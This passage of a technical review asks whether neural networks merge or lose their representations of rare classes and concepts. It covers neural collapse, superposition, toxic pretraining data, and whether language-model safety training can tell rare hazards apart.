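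*Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that a network can learn distinct features for rare classes and then partly lose them during training. The paper tracks a score that combines the separation between classes with the spread within them. The network was trained with a contrastive method, which pulls together the features of examples from the same class and pushes different classes apart. For rare classes, the score rose sharply, peaked at epoch 120 and then declined, while the score for common classes improved and stayed more stable. An earlier checkpoint would therefore have had better features for the rare classes. But this result comes from one training method, and a score for the whole rare group doesn't show whether any two rare classes merged.

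Other contrastive methods also do badly on rare classes. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) reports gaps between common and rare classes of 43.5 to 52.7 percentage points for three such methods. In one of the three, the medium and rare classes overlapped even in the training features. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can distort distances.

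### Fine-tuning larger vision models

Most of these networks learned from scratch on the imbalanced data. Language models usually get their safety training after much broader pretraining, so large pretrained vision models fine-tuned on imbalanced classes are a closer comparison.

*LIFT+* (2025) reports that fine-tuning all the layers of such a model improved accuracy on common classes but severely reduced it on rare ones. This happened even with a balanced starting point for the final layer and a loss that corrects for class frequency. The average features of different classes became more distinct, but within the rare classes, test images no longer related to their class mean the way training images did, and this caused the drop in accuracy. Training only the final layer left the features of different classes too similar, which limited accuracy on the common classes.

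*Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) tests whether Kang and colleagues' conclusion holds for fine-tuned models. In one experiment, the lower layers were trained with the ordinary loss and only the final layer with logit adjustment, which corrects the class scores for class frequency. This did about as well as training all the layers with the adjusted loss. The adjustment therefore worked mainly through the final layer and did little to improve the features of the rare classes.

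This supports half of the original conclusion. Correcting the final layer produces most of the gain from this kind of adjustment, but the features for rare classes may still be poor. When a model learns a safety behaviour in fine-tuning, a balanced loss might correct the final layer and still leave poor features for new examples of a rare hazard.

### Classes with no training examples

In the most extreme case of rarity, a class has a classifier vector but no training examples. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analyzed this case in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, averaging the loss within each class first so that every class with examples counted equally. At the minimum of this loss, the classifier vectors of the classes with examples are spread evenly, as in ordinary neural collapse, however much the classes differ in size. The vectors of all the empty classes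 merge into one, at right angles to the rest.

The merging has a simple cause. An empty class enters the loss only as a wrong answer, so training pushes its score down on every example. Suppose its classifier vector w has length 1, and let x̃ be the average of the class means that do have examples. The average score is then lowest when w points directly away from x̃:

w = −x̃ / ‖x̃‖

This direction is the same for every empty class, so their vectors coincide. Fang and colleagues also trained networks with no images in the rare classes, and the lengths of those classes' classifier vectors varied by about 0.01 percent or less. ResNet18 trained on seven common FashionMNIST classes, with no images from the other three, scored 64.59 percent across all ten. Adding six images per rare class raised this only to 66.13 percent.

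We can infer very little about the features from the merged classifier vectors, which merge because nothing in the training data distinguishes one empty class from another. The lower layers, which learned from other classes, still compute a feature vector for an input from an unseen class. Two unseen kinds of input may get quite different feature vectors if they differ in ways that also matter for the classes in training. Neither the theorem nor the unconstrained features model covers these vectors. The model assigns a free vector to each training example and has none for any other input.

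To test this, a researcher could freeze the network, collect a few labelled examples of each unseen class, and check whether their features separate. The nearest-mean result of Kang and colleagues comes close to such a test. Classes with fewer than 20 training images had little influence on the lower layers, yet the nearest-mean method correctly classified 28.1 percent of test images from these classes when choosing among 1,000 classes, where guessing would get 0.1 percent. Features learned mostly from other classes can therefore carry considerable information about a class the network has barely seen. They plausibly carry some about a class it has never seen, though probably less if that class differs from the others in an unusual way.

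### Models trained for one pass

Fang and colleagues trained for 350 passes over their data, and Kang and colleagues for 90. Language models can be pretrained with roughly one pass over a huge collection of text. Neural collapse appears only late in training, so a model trained only once on most of its text never reaches that phase for that text.

A single pass should also reduce the drift between training and test features if that drift comes from fitting the same few examples repeatedly, because nearly every example is then new to the model. During fine-tuning, however, a developer may go over a small set of safety examples several times, and rare cases in that set could suffer the kind of damage that *LIFT+* describes.

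The amounts of data are also hard to compare. A rare class in these experiments has perhaps 5 to 20 images. A rare hazard could appear thousands of times in a very large body of text and still make up a far smaller share of it than any class does of ImageNet-LT. The larger count should help and the smaller share should hurt, but experiments on image collections don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

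Researchers froze the image classifiers' features and fitted a new final layer, and found that low accuracy on a rare class was weak evidence that the network lacked the information. The same test is possible in a language model. The clearest evidence from these classifiers is of networks mistaking rare examples for common ones. That error resembles the garlic-oil case more than it resembles a confusion between two rare hazards.

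## Whether the theory carries over to language models

A language model ends in the same kind of layer as an image classifier, with one classifier vector for each token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word). It computes its feature vector from the text so far. Predicting the next token is a classification problem with classes of very unequal size, so minority collapse could in principle occur. However, most of the theory's assumptions fail in language models, and the classes are tokens rather than hazards. A related theory does predict that the representations of prompts with the same reply will merge, but for common prompts as well as rare ones.

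### Which assumptions hold

The proof of the merging threshold requires feature vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are classes. In a language model, the classes are tokens, and they far outnumber the dimensions. According to *To See the Unseen* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models have 262,144 tokens and between 1,152 and 5,376 dimensions, so even the largest has about 49 tokens per dimension. With fewer dimensions than classes, the optimization problem is no longer convex and the proof doesn't apply. But the shortage of dimensions doesn't force tokens to merge, because 262,144 vectors can all be different in 5,376 dimensions, even though they can't all be equally far apart.

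Neural collapse appears when training continues until the loss is close to zero. Such a low loss is impossible for most text, because the same words can continue in several ways. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives an example from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of at least 0.56 at that point. Developers also usually stop training after a few passes over the data.

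The same example, "Once upon a time", breaks the assumption that each input has one fixed label, but it is a very short input. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that a long stretch of text almost never appears twice in the training data, so each long context comes with only one next token. The assumption therefore fails for the first few words of a text and holds, in a narrow sense, for most of the rest.

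The threshold also depends on a penalty on the feature vectors, whereas ordinary training penalizes the network's weights. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, consider this mismatch one of the more worrying limits of this kind of analysis. How training applies weight decay also matters. Adam, a common algorithm for updating the weights, adds the decay to the gradient and rescales the two together, whereas its variant AdamW shrinks the weights directly. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that networks collapsed under Adam but not under AdamW, with the same total weight decay of 0.0005 and similar accuracy. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW. The experiment concerned the full pattern of neural collapse, so it doesn't show whether rare classes could merge under AdamW without the rest of the pattern.

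Weak regularization doesn't guarantee well-separated classes either. Garrod and colleagues studied a stack of linear layers with no penalty and found that depth alone favors arrangements with fewer dimensions. In the limit of many layers, the best arrangement of the kind they analyzed spaces the class means evenly around a circle. Ten classes would then be 36 degrees from their nearest neighbors, compared with 96 degrees in ordinary neural collapse, so they would be crowded but still distinct. They also found that random starting weights in a wide network have the opposite effect, which may be why such crowding is uncommon in practice.

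### Hazards are not classes

Suppose 30 of the million conversations in a developer's safety data concern one unusual hazard. A classifier with a label for each hazard would have a rare class for this one. A language model's classes are tokens. If the reply in all 30 conversations is "I can't help with that", every token the model has to predict is common across the data. The theory then doesn't apply to the hazard, because it has no rare class.

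This weakens the case for expecting minority collapse even where it seemed most likely. A refusal to listen to a baby's breathing is unusual, but "I", "can't" and "hear" are common tokens. In the garlic-oil case, "botulism" may be fairly rare, but the reply usually succeeds or fails before that word, at the prediction where the model either begins a warning, perhaps with "However", or carries on with the recipe.

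A few tokens are rare classes whose vectors merge, but hazards seldom depend on such tokens. The Gemma 3 vocabulary contains 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused, and *To See the Unseen* reports that the vectors for these tokens have collapsed together. This matches the result for classes with no training examples.

Tokens in the prompt can also be hard to tell apart. *TIDE* (2026) measured the distance between a small Llama model's internal vectors for sentences that differed by one token. Some pairs were very close, and pairs of numbers stayed close even in the last layer. In a medical question, the number could be the dose. This is a reason to test such cases, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the difference, because a linear probe might still separate the two sentences.

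### Prompts that get the same reply

Rare hazards might merge because they get the same reply, although the theory gives little reason to expect them to merge because they are rare. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) adapts the unconstrained features model to language. Each distinct context gets a free feature vector, and its label is the full set of next-token probabilities.

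They studied the best solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. The table of scores splits into two parts:

scores ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

The first part, L_in, stays finite and sets the relative probabilities of the tokens that follow each context. The second part, L_mm scaled by R, separates those tokens from all the others, and R grows without limit. L_mm depends only on *which* tokens ever follow a context, not on how often. As the second part comes to dominate, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens get feature vectors that point the same way. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse.

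Suppose replies about two hazards always begin with either "I" or "Sorry", and "I" begins 90 percent of replies about the first hazard and 50 percent of replies about the second. The gap between the scores of "I" and "Sorry" settles at log 9, or about 2.2, for the first hazard and at 0 for the second. The gap between these two tokens and the rest of the vocabulary keeps growing for both hazards, so the cosine between the two feature vectors approaches 1. The difference between the vectors that produces the 2.2 gap remains, and a probe could in principle find it. A cosine near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a distinction.

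If both hazards always get exactly the same reply, even this difference disappears. With the classifier vectors held fixed, the feature vector h of a context minimizes

π · loss(h) + (λ/2)‖h‖²

where π is the context's share of the data and the loss depends only on the probabilities of the next token. Two contexts with the same probabilities and the same share pose the same problem. The penalty makes that problem strictly convex, so it has only one solution, and both contexts get the same vector. If one of them is rarer, its π is smaller and its vector comes out shorter.

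Common hazards would merge in this way as well as rare ones. The merging is the within-class convergence of ordinary neural collapse, with "refuse" as the class. Adding examples of a rare hazard wouldn't prevent it if every example had the same stock refusal, but giving different hazards different replies would prevent it. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for tokens instead of contexts. Tokens that occur in identical contexts get the same vector, and tokens that occur in different contexts stay apart if the prediction error is small enough.

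Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on a four-layer transformer, the standard design for language models. The training data came from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The model had 128 dimensions, more than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and they trained it until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. Contexts with the same set of next tokens lined up, both in this model and in a 12-layer model trained on 100 stories. A real transformer can therefore behave as the theory predicts, but no large language model meets the conditions of these tests.

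The prediction also covers only the last-layer vector at a single position. A language model computes vectors for every token of the prompt, and it can use them when it writes later parts of the reply. If the reply names the hazard or suggests a specific helpline, the model needs information about which hazard it is. Two hazards could therefore share a feature vector just before the word "I" and still be easy to distinguish elsewhere in the network. Only measurement can show whether safety training in practice blurs hazards together, or even blurs harmful requests with harmless ones.

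### Rare distinctions take longest to learn

A model can also confuse two rare classes because training stopped too soon. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyzes the order in which a simplified model learns distinctions. Each distinction has a strength σ, a singular value of the table that records which tokens follow which contexts. With squared-error loss and small starting vectors, the model learns each distinction at a time proportional to 1/σ.

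Broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, tend to have larger singular values, so the model learns them first. When every context has one label, the singular value for the distinction between two classes with n contexts each is √n. Two classes with one context each would therefore take ten times as long to separate as two classes with 100 contexts each.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in a small experiment with two common classes and two rare ones, each rare class appearing in only one context. The model first assigned everything to the largest class. It began to separate the common classes at step 13 and gradually came to recognize the rare ones by step 30, but it kept confusing the two rare classes with each other until about step 55.

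If training had stopped at step 30, the result would have looked like minority collapse, but more training would have fixed it. More training doesn't separate the classes in a real minority collapse, because merging them is the best solution under the penalty. For a language model that sees most of its text once, slow learning seems the more likely cause of confusion between classes. I would want to see several checkpoints before calling such confusion a collapse.

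### Early measurements of collapse

Wu and Papyan ran the first broad test of neural collapse in language models. They trained 230 models on TinyStories, using 30 combinations of width and depth. The models ranged from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained each model for one, three or ten passes over the data, with weight decay of either 0.0005 or 0.1. The classes were the 29,233 tokens that occur in the stories. On average each token had about 16,000 examples, but the standard deviation was over 32,000.

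For each token, they averaged the feature vectors of all the contexts that came before it. They then used these averages to measure the four properties of neural collapse.

The spread of each token's representations fell in larger models and with longer training. The tokens' averages became more evenly dispersed, and the model's prediction more often matched the token with the nearest average. Weight decay of 0.1 strengthened these trends. But the averages did not line up with the classifier vectors, so one of the four properties did not appear. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in three versions of the language model BERT that developers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. Only the consistency of the alignment between averages and classifier vectors improved in all three.

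Models closer to collapse predicted new text better. To separate this from the effect of model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one model on the same data in different orders. Across these copies, agreement with the nearest average accounted for 49 percent of the variation in loss on new text, and within-token spread accounted for 19 percent. These are correlations from one small model design after a single pass over the data.

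Their measure of within-token spread depends on vector length because they divided the variance by the squared distance between two averages twice. Doubling the length of every vector would leave the ratio unchanged after one division, but the second division cuts the measure to a quarter. The class averages in their models got longer with width and training, so some of the apparent collapse may come from longer vectors. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this kind produced a false trend of about two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the same work.

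Abrahao also found that the average cosine cannot show that vectors are evenly spaced. If K vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(K − 1), whether they form an evenly spread simplex or any other arrangement.

In the pharmacy example, suppose opening hours and prescriptions share one direction, while overdoses and allergic reactions share the opposite one. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of −1. The average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron, even though the two kinds of emergency have merged completely. To detect the merging, a researcher has to look at how much the cosines vary.

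The identity undermines any claim of collapse that rests only on the average cosine, including Abrahao's earlier claim. Wu and Papyan found an average close to zero, but with so many tokens, centering alone would largely produce that. They also measured how much the cosine varied between pairs of tokens. It varied more in larger models, which suggests that overlap became concentrated in certain pairs. They did not report whether the tokens in those pairs were rare. The identity does not undermine the result of Fang and colleagues, because an average cosine can reach 1 only if every pair has a cosine of 1.

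### How much contexts differ before the same token

Abrahao measured 14 trained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. The measurements used each model's internal vectors one layer before the last. Abrahao grouped the contexts by the token that came next, sorted those tokens into ten broad categories, and divided the total variance of the vectors into three parts:

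| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is an outlier because its category averages lie almost on one line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size and barely changed when Abrahao increased the number of tokens from about 500 to between 24,000 and 26,000.

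Contexts before the same token are therefore far from merging in these models. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues, who predict merging only for contexts with the same full set of *possible* next tokens. Two Wikipedia passages may both continue with "the" but differ in which other tokens could have followed. Contexts that lead to stock refusals come much closer to meeting the condition, but Abrahao did not measure models with instruction or safety training. A large share of variance also doesn't show that any particular hazard is represented distinctly, since the variance might reflect topic or style.

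Abrahao argues that some of this variation is necessary. The proof covers a category of two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No" in reply to questions about whether two medicines are safe together. Let q be the model's probability of "Yes" when the choice is between these two, and let u be the difference between their classifier vectors. Then q is a logistic function of u · h plus a constant. If the right answer depends on the context, q has to vary, and the proof turns this into a minimum spread for the feature vectors:

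1. Let I be the information that the context gives about the choice, measured by how far q departs from its average q̄. The variance of q is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I.
2. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the variance of u · h is at least 16 times the variance of q.
3. The variance of u · h is at most ‖u‖²D, where D is the average squared distance of the feature vectors from their mean.

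Together, these give

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / ‖u‖².

If q is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half, then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37. If ‖u‖ = 1, D must be at least 1.5, so the vectors can't all coincide and full collapse within the category is impossible. The result is still a conjecture for more than two tokens.

Abrahao checked the inequality behind this bound on 286 pairs of tokens in four models. It held for every pair, but the median variance of u · h was 21 times the required minimum. In all 16 combinations of model and categories, the average vectors of different tokens in a category were more spread out where the choice depended more on context. Total variance had no consistent relationship with I. The bound therefore doesn't explain why contexts before the same token account for so much of the variance.

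The bound guarantees distinct representations only for inputs that differ in their next token. If the correct answer about one pair of medicines is "Yes" and about another is "No", a model that answers both correctly must represent the questions differently. But if the answer for two hazards is always "No", q is the same for both, I is zero, and their vectors can merge.

Even where the correct answers differ, the theorem shows only that correct behavior requires distinct representations, not that a model will learn either from a few examples. The quantity I measures the information that the model *uses*, so a model that ignores a rare exception and always answers "Yes" also has an I of zero, which is consistent with the bound.

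### Changes during training

Unlike real networks, the unconstrained features model ignores the content of inputs. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis used three artificial languages to study how much this matters. In the simplest, each input contained a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The loss did not take into account that some labels shared a color or shape.

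Early in training, around the thirtieth pass over the data, the feature vectors were grouped by color and shape. Red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares. By the ten-thousandth pass, this structure had largely disappeared and the labels were spread almost evenly. The largest models showed both the early structure and the later collapse most clearly.

The other two languages had simple grammars. The last layer still showed some structure at the end of training, most of all in narrow models learning the more complex grammar. Earlier layers could also keep structure that the last layer had lost.

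Inputs with different labels, such as red circles and red squares, moved further apart, and their representations no longer reflected what they had in common. Full collapse would erase differences between inputs with the same label, such as dark red and light red circles. If stock refusals act as a single label, training could erase differences between hazards in the same way. But the experiments used thousands of passes over small datasets, and it isn't clear how much would carry over to a single pass over fresh text.

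Abrahao tracked real models, the Pythia series, through pretraining and found a different final result. The share of variance between broad categories started at about 3 percent, peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first 512 steps, and then fell to about 6 percent. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, it went from 6.5 percent at step 4,000 to 11.4 percent at the end. The one-billion-parameter model was an exception and ended at 4.6 percent.

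OLMo-2, a separate model with one billion parameters, followed a similar path. Its share was 20.1 percent after about a billion tokens of text, 8.3 percent after 21 billion, and 12.4 percent after 1.3 trillion. Abrahao had set four criteria for a successful replication before the run, and the results met three.

These results are evidence against extending the synthetic findings directly to real language models, because broad structure partly returned instead of disappearing permanently. But the two studies measured different things. The categories' share of variance can fall because other variation has grown, even if the categories are as far apart as before. The representations of a few rare hazards could also merge without visibly changing the share for ten broad categories.

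*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports that fine-tuning on instructions or preferences after pretraining spreads a model's representations over more dimensions. This leaves more room for rare distinctions, but the result doesn't show that the model uses that room to represent them.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a dataset has N = 1,000,000 examples and the combined penalty λ_Z is 0.00001. These numbers are invented for illustration. By the threshold that Hong and Ling derived, rare classes stay apart if

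√n_B > Nλ_Z = 10,

which means that each needs more than 100 examples. It would be a mistake to conclude that a language model needs 100 examples of each hazard.

The first problem is the penalty, λ_Z. Nobody knows how to calculate it for a real training run, and the threshold is proportional to its square. The threshold would be 25 examples with half the penalty, 400 with twice the penalty, and 10,000 with ten times the penalty.

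It is also unclear whether N should count conversations or token predictions. If the million examples are conversations with 200-token replies, the model makes 200 million predictions. With N at 200 million and the same λ_Z, the threshold becomes 2,000², or 4 million occurrences of a token.

For groups of tokens, the number of different tokens in a group may matter more than how often they occur. Abrahao shows that weight decay penalizes a group's average classifier vector in proportion to that number. In a simplified model with two groups, a group with 1,000 different tokens gets an average vector a tenth as long as a group with 100, regardless of how often each group occurs. Real models show the same ordering, but the effect is much weaker.

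These counts don't measure how many examples of a hazard there are. If 20 conversations about a rare poison all have replies that begin with "I", they add 20 to the count for "I" and create no new class.

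## How often a concept must appear to be represented cleanly

Hazards are rarely classes in a language model's training, but the model still needs to represent internally that a hazard is present. Models have far more concepts to represent than dimensions, so concepts must share dimensions. A rare concept can end up with a direction that overlaps heavily with others, or with no direction at all. A few experiments show how often a concept must appear in training to avoid this problem, which is different from minority collapse.

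### Superposition

Networks often represent a concept as a direction, and the further an internal vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A space with d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network that uses them can store more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, any concept with an overlapping direction seems slightly present too.

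Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks. (They call each concept a "feature", which is not the same as a last-layer feature vector.) Each input is a list of numbers, one per concept. A number is zero if the concept is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 if it is present. The network squeezes the list x into a shorter list h and tries to rebuild it:

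h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one concept's direction. Training minimizes the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much concept i helps with the network's task.

A network with two dimensions for five concepts of unequal importance kept more of them when they appeared less often. When all five were always present, it represented the two most important with one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Rarity helped here because concepts interfere less when they seldom appear together.

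### Two concepts in one dimension

Suppose a network has only one dimension for two concepts, A and B. It can store only one of them, or store both in opposite directions, so that the hidden value h is A's value minus B's. If only one concept is present, the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero, and the network rebuilds the input perfectly. If both are present, they partly cancel.

Elhage and colleagues compared these arrangements for concepts of equal frequency, but the calculation also works for unequal ones. Let A have importance 1 and appear with probability p_A, and let B have importance I and appear independently with probability p_B. If the network leaves B out, its best guess is B's average value, and the loss is B's variance times its importance:

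I(p_B/3 − p_B²/4)

If the two share the dimension, errors occur only when both are present. Each rebuilt value is then off by the smaller of the two true values, and the average square of that is 1/6. The loss is

(1 + I) p_A p_B / 6.

The table gives both losses when A appears in half of all inputs.

| Importance of B | Frequency of B | Loss if B is left out | Loss if B shares |
|---|---|---|---|
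| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00033 | 0.00017 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 0.00066 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000067 | 0.00010 |

B gets a share of the dimension if it is as important as A, but none if it is only a fifth as important. B's own frequency hardly affects this, because making B ten times rarer divides both losses by ten. A's frequency has a larger effect. If A appeared in less than about a third of inputs, B would get a share even at a fifth of A's importance.

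For the dimension to represent only B, B would have to be about 124 times as important as A at a frequency of 1 in 100, and about 1,250 times as important at 1 in 1,000.

### When rarity gets a concept dropped

The ReLU removes the interference between concepts that point in opposite directions. But when five concepts are arranged in a pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so each concept partly activates its neighbors. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important concepts, each present 5 percent of the time, and made one rarer. The vectors of the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to one where the four common concepts formed two opposite pairs and the rare concept's vector was zero.

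Representing a fifth concept leaves less room for the other four, even on inputs where the fifth is absent. As the fifth becomes rarer, the benefit of representing it shrinks, while the other four remain just as crowded.

The figure of 2.5 is specific to this tiny network, and a model with thousands of dimensions can fit concepts in many more ways. Training also got stuck in worse arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best result. Whether a rare concept survives in a single training run may therefore depend partly on the random starting weights.

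### Overlap compared with merging

Minority collapse happens because a penalty on vector length outweighs the benefit of separating rare classes, and it can happen even when there are more than enough dimensions. Superposition is mainly a response to a shortage of dimensions, although *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even when there were enough dimensions to keep the concepts apart.

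Overlap also does less damage than merging classes. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.31 interfere with each other, but a later layer or a probe can usually still tell which is present. Only dropping concepts does as much damage as merging, because inputs that differ only in two dropped concepts get identical vectors. Overlap also differs from merging in that a rare concept can overlap with a common one.

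Concepts did merge in the toy networks, but only when they were more common. Elhage and colleagues put six concepts into two dimensions, in three pairs whose members always appeared together. When each pair appeared in less than about 5 percent of inputs, all six concepts kept separate directions. As the pairs became more common, the two concepts within each pair merged, one pair after another, and the network kept only their sum. All three pairs had merged by the time each appeared in about a quarter of inputs.

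The model represented concepts that never appeared together as opposite directions. Two unusual hazards rarely appear in the same prompt, so this result gives little reason to expect them to merge.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing how frequency affects the representation of a safety-relevant concept. The researchers began with a toy transformer that had four dimensions to represent 12 kinds of sequence. They measured the *entanglement* of each kind, which is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other kind. With 12 directions in four dimensions, average entanglement can't go below 0.43, and it was around 0.8 in their model. Underrepresented sequences had higher entanglement, which fell sharply towards the average when the researchers added more of those sequences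 to the data.

This measure counts concepts represented in opposite directions as completely entangled, but the networks of Elhage and colleagues could recover such pairs without error except when both concepts were present. High entanglement therefore does not always indicate missing information.

For the main experiment, they pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. All versions saw the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

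They then trained linear probes to recognize toxic statements from the activations of each attention head (a part of the network that carries information between tokens). The probes used 8,960 statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset, which people had rated for toxicity. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval) in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the one trained with none, and more heads had especially high accuracy. Of the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 6 in the model trained without it.

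The average gain of about one point is small. The model trained on C4 alone could already separate toxic statements from others to some degree, so it did represent the concept, though less clearly. Li and colleagues describe the result as a less entangled representation, but they measured entanglement only in the toy transformer. They also compared probes only at 0 and 25 percent, so how the results change between those levels is unknown.

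### Controlling toxicity afterwards

The effect on behavior was much larger. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. They scored the output from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much the intervention damaged the model in general. The table compares the model trained with no 4chan text to the one trained with 10 percent.

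| Steering | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | Real Toxicity, 0% | Real Toxicity, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the clean model without steering and less toxic at every level of steering. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, whereas a less entangled direction should cause less general damage. Comparing the models at equal damage is fairer. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 10 percent model beat strong steering of the clean one at a much lower loss. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage mostly disappears at higher strengths, where a score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85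 is about as good as 13.3 at 2.88.

The benefit also appeared without steering. After preference training with DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10 percent model. After fine-tuning on good examples, the difference was smaller, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5 percent to the 10 percent model, a gap of 15 requests that could be chance.

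Steered toxicity was lowest at 10 percent 4chan text and rose above that, though the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity up to 25 percent. A clearer representation therefore can't fully explain why control became easier. Even the 5 percent mixture contained about a billion tokens of toxic text, far more than any unusual hazard is likely to have. The experiment shows that going from traces of a concept to a great deal of it helps, but it gives little evidence about going from 20 examples to 200.

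### Filtering out medicine

Other studies support parts of this result. Li and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that models trained on filtered text were worse at identifying toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites Maini and colleagues, who found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made a safety-trained model easier to attack. But *Deep Ignorance* itself reports that filtering out text related to biological threats worked well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the evidence on harmful pretraining data as mixed.

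*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe output, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results for unsteered models. It also reports that fine-tuning on only safe images raised the unsafe rate at every level of contamination, so exposure during pretraining doesn't reliably make later control easier. The study measured outputs, not representations.

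In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical tokens from the training text. A linear probe could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well in these models as in unfiltered ones, and the small gap closed as the models grew. When they then trained the models to refuse health questions, the filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary questions.

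They explain that medicine differs from toxicity because a model that has seen almost no medical text can recognize it by its unfamiliarity. Toxic statements mostly use familiar words, so recognizing them requires examples of how people combine those words.

A second probe, which Rathi and Radford trained to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, supports this explanation. It performed poorly on the filtered models and better on the unfiltered one. Both subjects had become rare, and although each was still distinct from everything else, the distinction between them had blurred. The concern is that two rare hazards could become hard to tell apart in the same way.

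The filtering result isn't evidence of minority collapse, though, because the models probably never learned the difference. Filtering removed the text they would have learned it from. That text also covered a real subject with a large vocabulary. Learning to tell two hazards apart may take much less text if their names or ingredients already appear often in other contexts.

### Counting examples of a fact

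For factual knowledge, researchers can count examples directly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a single linear function from the model's representation of the subject (France) to its representation of the answer (Paris). They then used the function to edit the subject's representation to try to make the model give a different answer, and counted how often this worked.

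Editing worked more than 90 percent of the time once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

In the OLMo models, these thresholds held at checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, although a thousand appearances are a roughly fifty times larger share of the data at the first checkpoint than at the last. The absolute count therefore seems to matter more than the share. In classifiers with a fixed penalty, however, increasing the number of common examples can push rare classes together. The OLMo result is a correlation across relations that also differ in other ways, and an average for a relation can hide very rare pairs.

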